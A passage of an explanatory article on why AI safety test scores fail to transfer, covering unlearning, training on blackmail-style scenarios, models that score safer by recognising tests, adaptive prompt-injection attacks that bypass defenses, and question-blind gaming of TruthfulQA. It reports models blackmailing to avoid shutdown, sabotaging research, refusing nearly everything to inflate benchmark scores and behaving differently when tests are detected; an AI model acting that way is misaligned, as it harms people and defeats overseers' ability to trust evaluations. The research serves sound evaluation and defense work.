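| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 0.93 |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 0.56 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 0.38 |
| simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 0.21 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 0.16 |

RMU and simNPO look almost identical on direct questions. Under attack, the simNPO model recovered most of its knowledge, while the RMU model recovered very little. But RMU also left the model only able to guess on the safe neighboring questions and lowered its MMLU score from 60% to 40%.

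The standard retain set can miss this kind of damage. On Zephyr-7B, another small model, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about one point but cut accuracy on the neighboring biology questions from 98% to 47%. Few MMLU questions are about microbiology, so a model can lose much of its knowledge of the subject with little effect on its average score. The exact size of the loss is less certain because an AI model, GPT-5.2, wrote the neighboring questions, there are only 100 for each field, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions.

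### Training on scenarios with the same plot

Unlearning methods often had direct contact with the test questions. Kutasov and colleagues studied what happens when the training items are new but follow the test's design. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such dilemmas as tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

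The researchers first trained the model on examples of good behavior in situations very like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. For training, the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or word fragments) in which the AI did not take the unethical option. The trained model's rate of unethical behavior on the test fell only to 15%.

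The next version used the same kind of scenario with better responses. The researchers gave the model extra instructions while generating the transcripts, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation, while the earlier ones had tended to pass over the chance to misbehave without comment. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

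The gain on these tests did not carry over to the held-out measures in an older version of Anthropic's broader automated audit, even though the problem looked nearly solved on the tests alone.

The best alternative dataset was quite different from the tests. In it, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asks the AI for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The user faces the dilemma, while the AI has no tools and takes no action. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate on the three tests to about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the audit.

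However, the datasets differ in more than their resemblance to the test. Claude also rewrote each answer in the advice dataset to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewriting, the advice data left the misalignment rate at 19%, barely below where it started and well above the 3% from the better test-like scenarios. So data unlike the test did not help much unless the answers were also good. A cleaner experiment would rewrite the answers in the test-like scenarios the same way and then compare the two models on the audit.

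Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern, though they differ in many other ways. Of these models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on data that resembles the test risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much to fix the misalignment itself. They consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. The test items then cover most of what the developer wants to fix, so few untested cases remain for the gain to transfer to. They see blackmail in a fictional office, by contrast, as a symptom of a much broader failure.

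Good results on the original blackmail tests also do not mean that similar failures are gone. In a follow-up, Anthropic explored a wide range of new simulated workplaces and again found behavior it considered concerning.

### Optimizing for one benchmark or for several

A training method can become specialized to a test even if it uses no test items or imitations of them. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents invented training methods for small open models, saw how each trained model scored, and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve on but could not see the test examples, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data.

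When methods were scored on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap; the negative figure means the model got worse. The average transfer ratio, which divides the gain on the other benchmarks by the gain on the first, was about −0.07.

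Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks the team had not optimized for, the average change was at most 0.03 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the reason is that a model can score higher on a single benchmark by refusing more. Some methods got very high scores on HarmBench or StrongREJECT by refusing nearly everything, and the researchers had to use a separate check on harmless requests to disqualify them.

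In the main experiments, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one of them received a zero. The leading methods beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for each of the ten failures studied, which included deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. They also did better in almost all the Petri audits. The benchmarks for each failure came from different sources and used different framings, so a trick that worked on one was unlikely to work on the rest.

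Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring model was not always the safest. For prompt injection, the audit rated harmful behavior at 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for a method in the middle of the leaderboard, and 2.1 for the top method. For deception, it rated the middle method at 5.4 and the top method at 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they do not conclude that the benefit levels off. But the results suggest that most of the real improvement came early and that later benchmark gains brought much less.

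### Learning how tests are built

A model's training data may include a lot of text about benchmarks even if it contains none of a given benchmark's items or imitations of them. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text alone can raise a safety score. They generated about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven common traits of tests, such as ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals, placeholder text and checkable answers. They then trained three open models on these documents and compared them with the originals. As controls, they trained Qwen3 and GLM 4.7 Flash on random web pages, and for Nemotron they used a model trained on a different set of synthetic documents from earlier research.

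The table shows how often each model refused harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, and how often it took a harmful action in agentic misalignment scenarios.

| Model | Version | AgentHarm refusals | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Original | 9.7% | 39.7% |
| | Trained on test traits | 30.7% | 2.8% |
| | Control | 16.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 | Original | 8.0% | 37.0% |
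| | Trained on test traits | 22.7% | 8.8% |
| | Control | 5.1% | 41.7% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Original | 50.0% | 18.7% |
| | Trained on test traits | 43.4% | 8.3% |
| | Control | 44.9% | 8.0% |

Nemotron and Qwen3 became much safer by both measures, and their controls did not improve as much. The results for GLM 4.7 Flash are mixed. After the training, it refused fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm, and its refusals on StrongREJECT fell from 95.5% to 85.8%. When it did engage with an AgentHarm task, its responses were less harmful than before, while the control's did not improve. Its harmful actions in the agentic scenarios also fell by more than half, but they fell just as far after training on random web pages, so that drop probably had nothing to do with knowledge of tests.

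Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and evaluators check for such remarks. Deckenbach and colleagues used another AI model to exclude every response that contained one. In the remaining responses, the average refusal rate was still higher than the original model's, by 8.9 points for Nemotron and 9.1 points for Qwen3. A developer who checked only for explicit mentions of testing would have missed the effect.

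It is harder to show that these models were safer only on tests. The documents discussed ethical dilemmas and harmful requests, so the models may have learned something from them about good behavior in general. The Triggers benchmark offers a partial check because it has a hypothetical and a real version. Nemotron's refusals rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical version and by 0.5 on the real one, as expected if it was responding to signs of a test. But Qwen3's rose by 15 points on both. Nemotron also became more cautious with harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusing 12.2% of them, up from 4.5%.

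Signs of a test do not always make a model more careful. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that outright refusals dropped by 5.8 points when a request was framed as hypothetical. Perhaps the models treated the harm as imaginary. Only 24 of the models could detect tests better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.714.

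Larger commercial models seem to be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activations largely separate tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on the model's behavior. Deckenbach and colleagues recommend making tests more like real use and keeping descriptions of test methods out of training data, though the second would be difficult for any published method.

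### Training in one domain that helped elsewhere

Narrow training may still produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for good behavior, such as admitting uncertainty, avoiding unnecessary risks and correcting a false claim. The comparison model received the same amount of training, but only on the usual data.

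In the strictest version of the experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects, and its scores across all 19 were 11.3 points higher on average. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and one evaluation got significantly worse. The model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, which have little in common with conversations about health, rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Transfer also worked in the other direction, with a model trained on conversations that excluded health and science improving on evaluations of health and mental health.

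A broader version of the training covered 12 domains and improved scores on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, by 9.1 points on average. Scores on new conversations like those used in training rose by 20.1 points. Treating that as the benchmark gain gives a transfer ratio of about 0.45, but this is only a rough guide because the evaluations use different scales.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several less flattering explanations for the broader model's gains. It refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the broader model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

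They also considered whether the model had merely become better at noticing tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use real user traffic, which should contain fewer signs of a test. The model improved on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The evaluations based on real traffic may have had less room for improvement. Still, they are the closest to deployment, so a developer should probably expect a gain nearer 3.6 points.

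### When narrow training seems to transfer

The health and blackmail experiments both used narrow data, but resemblance to the test seems to threaten transfer more than a narrow subject does. The health conversations covered one subject and looked nothing like the evaluations, so the model could not have improved by learning to recognize an evaluation's plot. In the blackmail experiment, Anthropic's test-like scenarios could take place in any industry, but all had the same plot as the test.

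The behavior rewarded in training also matters. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations used in the broader version but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, it showed no significant improvement, while the model rewarded for good behavior improved significantly on seven, so the conversations alone were not enough to produce the gains. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they replaced responses that merely avoided the unethical option with responses that explained why it was wrong, although they measured this with scores on the test itself.

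A little variety in the form of the training data can also help. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted of simple chats, and its researchers believe this left the model unprepared for situations where it could act through software tools. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chats, although the tools were not useful for the tasks. The model then improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

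Transfer is weaker when the training only describes good behavior. OpenAI's March 2026 study *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added a midtraining stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training on tasks. One version was trained on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose the right action, another was trained on documents in which they chose the wrong one, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

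On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected, with the one that had read about well-behaved AIs first. The gap was smaller on questions taken from a textbook. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the training worked, but in chat evaluations, the models that had read about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs got similar scores on all but two tests. On one of those two, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

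Anthropic got a better result from documents. Kutasov and colleagues combined text about Claude's constitution with stories about admirable AIs and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was specifically about blackmail. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. OpenAI suggests trying other kinds of documents, more data and an earlier start next.

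Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on a large set of alignment evaluations across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rank the models identically. Improvement on one held-out benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another. A developer who has trained on test-like data would learn more from a broad audit, or from several benchmarks that each differ from the training data in their own way.

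## Why do defenses that stop a fixed list of attacks fail later?

A developer can fit a defense to a list of attacks, much as one can fit a model to a test. Suppose a company collects 500 published prompt injections and builds a filter for its AI agent that stops 99% of them. The company knew those attacks when it built the filter, but after release, attackers can respond to the filter itself. They can send a few messages, see which ones it blocks and write something different. Unlike a hospital whose new X-ray machine happens to cause errors in a classifier, these attackers are deliberately looking for inputs that the defense misses.

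Researchers call a list of attacks that existed before the defense a static attack set. Adaptive attacks, by contrast, target the defense being tested.

The company's filter could reach 99% without recognizing malicious intent. If nearly all of the 500 injections are commands, the filter only has to block commands, and an attacker could get past it by phrasing an injection as a polite suggestion.

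### Averages and worst cases

A score on a static set is usually an average, while security depends on the worst case. Let d(x, a) be 1 if the defense holds when an attacker uses attack a on task x, and 0 if it fails. Then:

static score = average of d(x, a) over all tasks and all listed attacks

worst-case score = average over tasks of the minimum of d(x, a) over every attack the rules allow

In an invented example, a tester tries four listed attacks on each of ten tasks. Five of the 40 attempts succeed, each on a different task, so the static score is 35/40, or 87.5%. But an attacker who can pick the right attack for each task succeeds on five of the ten tasks, so the score per task is only 50%. If someone invents a fifth attack that works on three of the remaining tasks, the per-task score falls to 20%, even though the defense hasn't changed. Trying more attacks can lower the per-task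 score but never raise it, so on any given set of tasks the tested score is an upper limit on the true one.

Suppose the developer adds a filter that recognizes the wording of four of the five successful attacks. The static score rises from 87.5% to 97.5%. If attackers can get past the filter by rewording those four attacks, and the fifth still works, the worst-case score stays at 20%, so the transfer ratio is zero.

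### Re-testing image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the longest record of this problem. The attacker may change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, and a classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Calculating this exactly is usually impractical, so researchers run attack algorithms and report the classifier's accuracy against those attacks.

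Here the fixed list consists of algorithms rather than ready-made images. Most of them rely on the classifier's gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. A defense can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness, without reducing the number of images that mislead the classifier. The gradient-based algorithms then fail and the defense looks strong, but a better search can still find those images.

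*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not mathematically proven, to withstand an attacker who knew how they worked. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to attackers. Attacks designed for each defense defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

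The re-test did not overturn the original claims for two of the defenses. Both used adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on images altered to mislead it. One still labeled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. The other labeled only 15% correctly, even though the attacker could change each pixel only about half as much, but its creators had claimed only 16%.

One of the failed defenses changed how the classifier represents pixel colors. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defense, and accuracy fell to 30%. The classifier did worse than with adversarial training alone, probably because it had trained against a weaker attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

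Researchers then quickly took up adaptive testing, using it on almost no new defenses in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defenses from leading conferences, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all of the original papers included adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one.

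Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every published defense fails. They didn't choose them for weakness either. They thought the creators of one defense "seemed to have done everything right" and expected it to resist their attacks. One version's robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, and another's from 30% to 11%. The defense kept some robustness, but even the better version was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

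### What standard attack suites changed

Fitting an attack to each defense takes expertise, and few people have time to check everyone else's work. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a minimum test that takes less work. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every classifier. Each attack still searches for weaknesses in the classifier under test, so the suite is adaptive in that sense, but nobody redesigns the attacks for each defense.

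Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components, taken from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, and 13 fell by more than 10 percentage points. More than half fell by less than 5 points, so many of the original figures were only slightly too high.

The reported figures were a poor guide to which gains were real. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 47.0% and kept 44.0% under the suite. A version that used extra training data went from 62.5% to 59.5%, so its lead over standard adversarial training stayed at 15.5 points, a transfer ratio of 1. The CIFAR-10 defense with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. Its 21.7-point lead became a 7.6-point deficit, a ratio of −0.35.

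The suite also counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. One defense had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. Against the four attacks separately, it scored 79.3%, 40.0%, 32.3% and 20.4%, an average of 43.0%. Under the suite's rule, it scored 18.5%. Even that was too high, because Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, reduced it to 7.4% with a simple adaptive attack.

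RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on the suite, with more than 120 evaluations in its early version. It excludes three kinds of defense, including randomized ones, that often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness. These exclusions make the scores more reliable, but the leaderboard covers fewer ideas. It also uses an automatic check to flag suspicious results, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that anyone has found with another attack. The extra column is useful because developers can fit new defenses to a fixed suite, just as they can to a list, which is partly why Croce and colleagues invited outside attacks.

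More consistent testing made it clearer which ideas worked. The leading entries were still variants of adversarial training, improved by extra data and better training procedures. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and finds that robust classifiers still lose substantial ordinary accuracy. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to larger models and does not protect against kinds of attack left out of training.

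### The same gap in language models

Many researchers went back to fixed lists of attacks when they began to defend language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

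In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses against both static and adaptive attacks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated chat, banking, office and travel software, and some of the data it reads contains instructions injected by an attacker. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. They ran static attacks on 420 cases and six adaptive attacks on 40 cases.

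For agents based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful static attack on each defense had an average success rate of 21.7% across the seven defenses, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 11.5 points. The defenses that did best against static attacks were also vulnerable to adaptive ones. For example, the attack success rate against a filter called PIGuard rose from under 6% to 50% on the Qwen model.

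Attackers getting around the defenses explains only part of this increase, because the best attack on the undefended Qwen model also became more successful, rising from 46.2% to 57.5%. The adaptive attacks may be stronger, and He and colleagues deliberately picked 40 cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable. A fairer measure is how much of each defense's improvement over no defense remained. The table uses success rates averaged over all the attacks of each kind, and on these averages the undefended model scored about the same in both tests. The last row is RETA, the researchers' own defense.

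| Defense (Qwen3-4B) | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 32.1% | |
| PIGuard | Classifier flags injections | 3.3% | 33.8% | −0.06 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training to ignore instructions in data | 3.5% | 12.5% | 0.66 |
| MELON | Second run with the user's request replaced, to see if the actions stay the same | 3.9% | 20.8% | 0.38 |
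| PromptGuard | Classifier flags injections | 10.3% | 27.9% | 0.18 |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | 17.1% | 16.3% | 0.98 |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the data stop a model from repeating a secret | 23.4% | 27.9% | 0.42 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 29.1% | 28.3% | 0.90 |
| RETA | Training to check each action against the user's request | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.96 |

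Of the seven existing defenses, PIGuard, a filter, had the best result against static attacks and the worst against adaptive ones. Its entire gain disappeared under adaptive attacks, and the same happened on the Llama model. Sandwiching, a simple reminder, had a mediocre static result but kept nearly all of its gain, and only MetaSecAlign did better against adaptive attacks. A developer relying on the static results would have wrongly chosen PIGuard over Sandwiching.

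### Two explanations for the gap

He et al. attribute the gap to two causes. The first is that the defenses check whether text looks or behaves like a known injection, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. An attacker can reword an injection without changing its goal. The two classifiers kept the least of their gains, which fits this explanation. Sandwiching at least reminds the model what the user asked for, which may be why its gain survived.

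The second cause is narrow training data. Existing training-based defenses learn from a few handwritten attack templates. Adding attacks from an automated attacker does not necessarily broaden the data, because such an attacker tends to find one approach that works and repeat it. In a pilot experiment, the generated attacks clustered around two templates. The model trained on them became more resistant to similar attacks, but the success rate of an attack family absent from its training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

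RETA addresses both causes. It rewards an attacker model for successful attacks and gives it a further reward for using strategies unlike earlier ones. The defending model then trains on the successful attacks and is rewarded for rejecting the attacker's task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time against the Qwen model and 3.75% against the Llama model.

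Comparisons between versions of RETA support the explanation. When the defending model trained only on static attacks, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 50% of cases. Training on the varied attacks reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method reduced it to 7.5%.

RETA's result needs an independent test because its creators chose and ran the attacks themselves, as did most of the teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues later broke. The 7.5% is 3 cases out of 40, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 2% and 20%. Agents using RETA also sometimes identified an injection in their reasoning and still carried it out. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen agent finished the user's task less often with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%).

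### The case for keeping static tests

Adaptive tests take a lot of work, so He and colleagues used fewer than a tenth as many cases in their adaptive test as in the static one. Each case requires repeated attempts against the working defense, and testers must start over for each new defense. A static set needs only one run per attack, and the next team can reuse it unchanged.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defense may therefore seem to have improved only because the tester was less capable.

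This makes scores hard to compare across papers. Nasr and colleagues had a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, while the best attack that He and colleagues tried reached 25%. Sandwiching, whose gain held up well in the table, failed more than 95% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' earlier study. For one of their attacks, He and colleagues used that study's default settings, but the two teams tested different models and sets of cases. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses either, because they followed each original paper's test procedure.

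Static sets can also usefully measure how well a defense stops people who reuse published attacks. Many people who misuse a chatbot will copy a prompt from the internet and may give up if it fails. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 attempts use published attacks, 50 come from skilled attackers, and all of them would succeed without a filter. A filter that stops 98% of the published attacks and none of the others reduces successes by 93%, to 69. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, even though they bypassed every detector they tested.

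That argument works only if the list resembles the attacks people try. A company could sample recent attempts from its own logs and weight them by how often they occur, whereas a list of jailbreaks from an old paper may contain attacks that nobody uses any more. The calculation also counts every success equally. If the 50 skilled attackers are the ones trying to steal money or build a weapon, a 93% reduction is a poor measure of the harm that remains.

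### Which claims each test can support

A static test measures how often a defense stops a fixed set of known attacks. Developers can rerun it after each update to see whether an old weakness has returned. If a published attack succeeds, the test also disproves a claim that the defense is secure. But a high score doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail, and it is weak evidence about which of two defenses would hold up better.

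When adaptive attacks fail, the result shows only that these testers, with this much access and this many attempts, did not break the defense. Developers who want to claim a gain over an older defense also need to test both defenses with similar attack effort. If the testers optimize their attacks only against the older one, the new defense will look better than it is.

Only a proof can rule out every attack. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose robust accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy was between those two figures. Such proofs cover only the changes that the rules allow, such as small adjustments to pixels.

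For AI agents, perhaps the closest equivalent is having the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data, so that the data cannot redirect the plan. He et al. did not compare RETA with such systems because current benchmarks make a fair comparison difficult. On some tasks, planning ahead makes the injection irrelevant, while on others the agent can't do what the user wants unless the data influences its next step.

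## Can a safety test be passed from the wording alone?

A filter that recognizes attacks by their phrasing fails once attackers rephrase them. Similarly, a model can pass a safety test from the wording alone if surface cues, such as length or negation, distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Surface cues usually get into a test by accident. In a quiz about common misconceptions, for example, the false answers state a myth, such as that shaved hair grows back thicker. The true answers mostly deny one, so many of them begin with "No" or "Nothing happens". A test-taker who always picks the denial will therefore do well.

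The cue can be stronger if people write one kind of answer and a machine writes the other. ChatGPT generated the hallucinated examples in *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In the question-answering part, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

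Cues can also appear when researchers reuse answers for a new purpose, as happened with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a language model repeats popular falsehoods. In the original version, the model answers in its own words, so the creators wrote many reference answers that paraphrased one another to help with grading. Those paraphrases later became options in a multiple-choice version, where they helped reveal which answer was right.

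### Passing with the questions hidden

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how to do well on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. They used two rules:

1. Eliminate any answer that implies another answer on the list. Only one answer can be right, and if the eliminated answer were true, the other would be true as well.
2. Choose the answer that differs most from the rest.

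One TruthfulQA item has four options about whether water can turn into wine. One option denies it, one says it can happen, one says miracles make it possible, and one says Jesus did it. The options about miracles and Jesus both imply that it can happen, so the elimination rule removes them and leaves a guesser with even odds between the other two. The odd-one-out rule picks the only denial, which TruthfulQA counts as correct. Neither rule requires reading the question or knowing anything about chemistry or religion.

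Turner and Kurzeja examined 256 items and found only 37 that neither rule worked on. Their combined strategy was to count the options left after each rule and guess among the smaller set. Applied perfectly, it would be right 79.6% of the time, though an error in their labels may make that figure slightly too high. Random guessing would be right 22.4% of the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules with the question hidden, it scored 66.6%. GPT-4 had scored 60% on the full questions when it was released.

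In HaluEval's question-answering part, calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 62.6% of the time. The best length thresholds for dialogues and summaries also beat GPT-3.5, with accuracies of 82.6% and 67.4%. Turner and Kurzeja chose each threshold on the data they tested it on, but fitting one number to thousands of answers leaves little room for overfitting, so this hardly affects the results.

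The revised version of TruthfulQA responds by offering only one true and one false answer to each question, so neither is the odd one out. Where possible, the false answer resembles the true one in format and length.

The revised version could still be gamed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answers to half of the revised items without showing it the questions. On the other half, it picked the true answer 83% of the time (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

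### Six features of style

That 83% does not all come from style. Many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements, and a model that knows some biology can reject a false one without seeing the question. To isolate style, Namjoo and colleagues built a question-blind classifier that receives only six numbers about each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much of it consists of hedges, such as "probably"
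- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier uses logistic regression, a simple method that weights each feature and adds up the results. Namjoo and colleagues tested it on the revised TruthfulQA, which has 790 usable pairs of answers (1,580 answers). They kept both answers to a question together when they split the data into training and test sets. The classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, with an AUC of 0.715.

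To see how much this is worth, imagine someone who knows the right label for a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. If guessing works with probability g, that person's accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With two possible labels, g is 0.5, and an accuracy of 68.9% gives a k of about 0.38. The classifier does as well as someone who knows 38% of the labels and flips a coin for the rest. The same formula allows a rough comparison between tests with different numbers of options.

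| Test | Method that never sees the question | Accuracy | Guessing | Equivalent share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original multiple choice | Elimination and odd-one-out rules, applied by Gemini | 66.6% | 22.4% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA, revised | Six features | 68.9% | 50% | 38% |
| TruthfulQA, revised | Trained language model | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| HaluEval question answering | Length threshold | 93.3% | 50% | 87% |
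| MMLU | Trained language model | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Trained language model | 41% | 10% | 34% |

The last two rows also come from Chandak and colleagues. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers. These machine-written options seem to have made the right answer easier to spot, even though having more options should make guessing harder.

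In TruthfulQA, the classifier tells true answers from false ones mostly by negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the classifier's AUC falls to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a denial is often the appropriate response to a question about a myth. But a model could improve its score by denying more claims of every kind, including surprising ones that are true.

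Namjoo and colleagues ran the same classifier on 13 other benchmarks. On HaluEval question answering, its AUC was 0.973, and removing the length features lowered this to 0.544. On MedHallu, which contrasts conclusions from medical research with hallucinated answers written by a model, the AUC was 0.821. Word count alone reached 0.710, so length was not the only cue.

A benchmark can also inherit cues from another benchmark whose examples it reuses. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and the six features gave an AUC of 0.971 on that portion. The same features did little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (AUC 0.525), and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning (AUC 0.509).

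### Pruning the most revealing pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then tried to repair TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that did most to help the classifier. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Fit the classifier to all the remaining answers and record the weight it gives each feature.
2. For each feature, measure the average difference between true and false answers across the dataset.
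3. For each pair, measure the difference between its own true and false answers, in units of the feature's standard deviation.
4. Score the pair by adding up its differences, each multiplied by the size of the feature's weight. Count only the features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset.
5. Remove the highest-scoring pair and repeat from the start, until the classifier's AUC is 0.53 or lower.
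6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53.

In symbols, the score of pair i is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δ_{i,f}|, over the features f on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset

where β_f is the weight of feature f and Δ_{i,f} is the pair's standardized difference on it. Suppose the classifier gives the number of negations a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.1. If a pair's true answer is two standard deviations higher on negation and one higher on length, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If the true answer is shorter than the false one, against the general pattern, length adds nothing and the score is 1.6.

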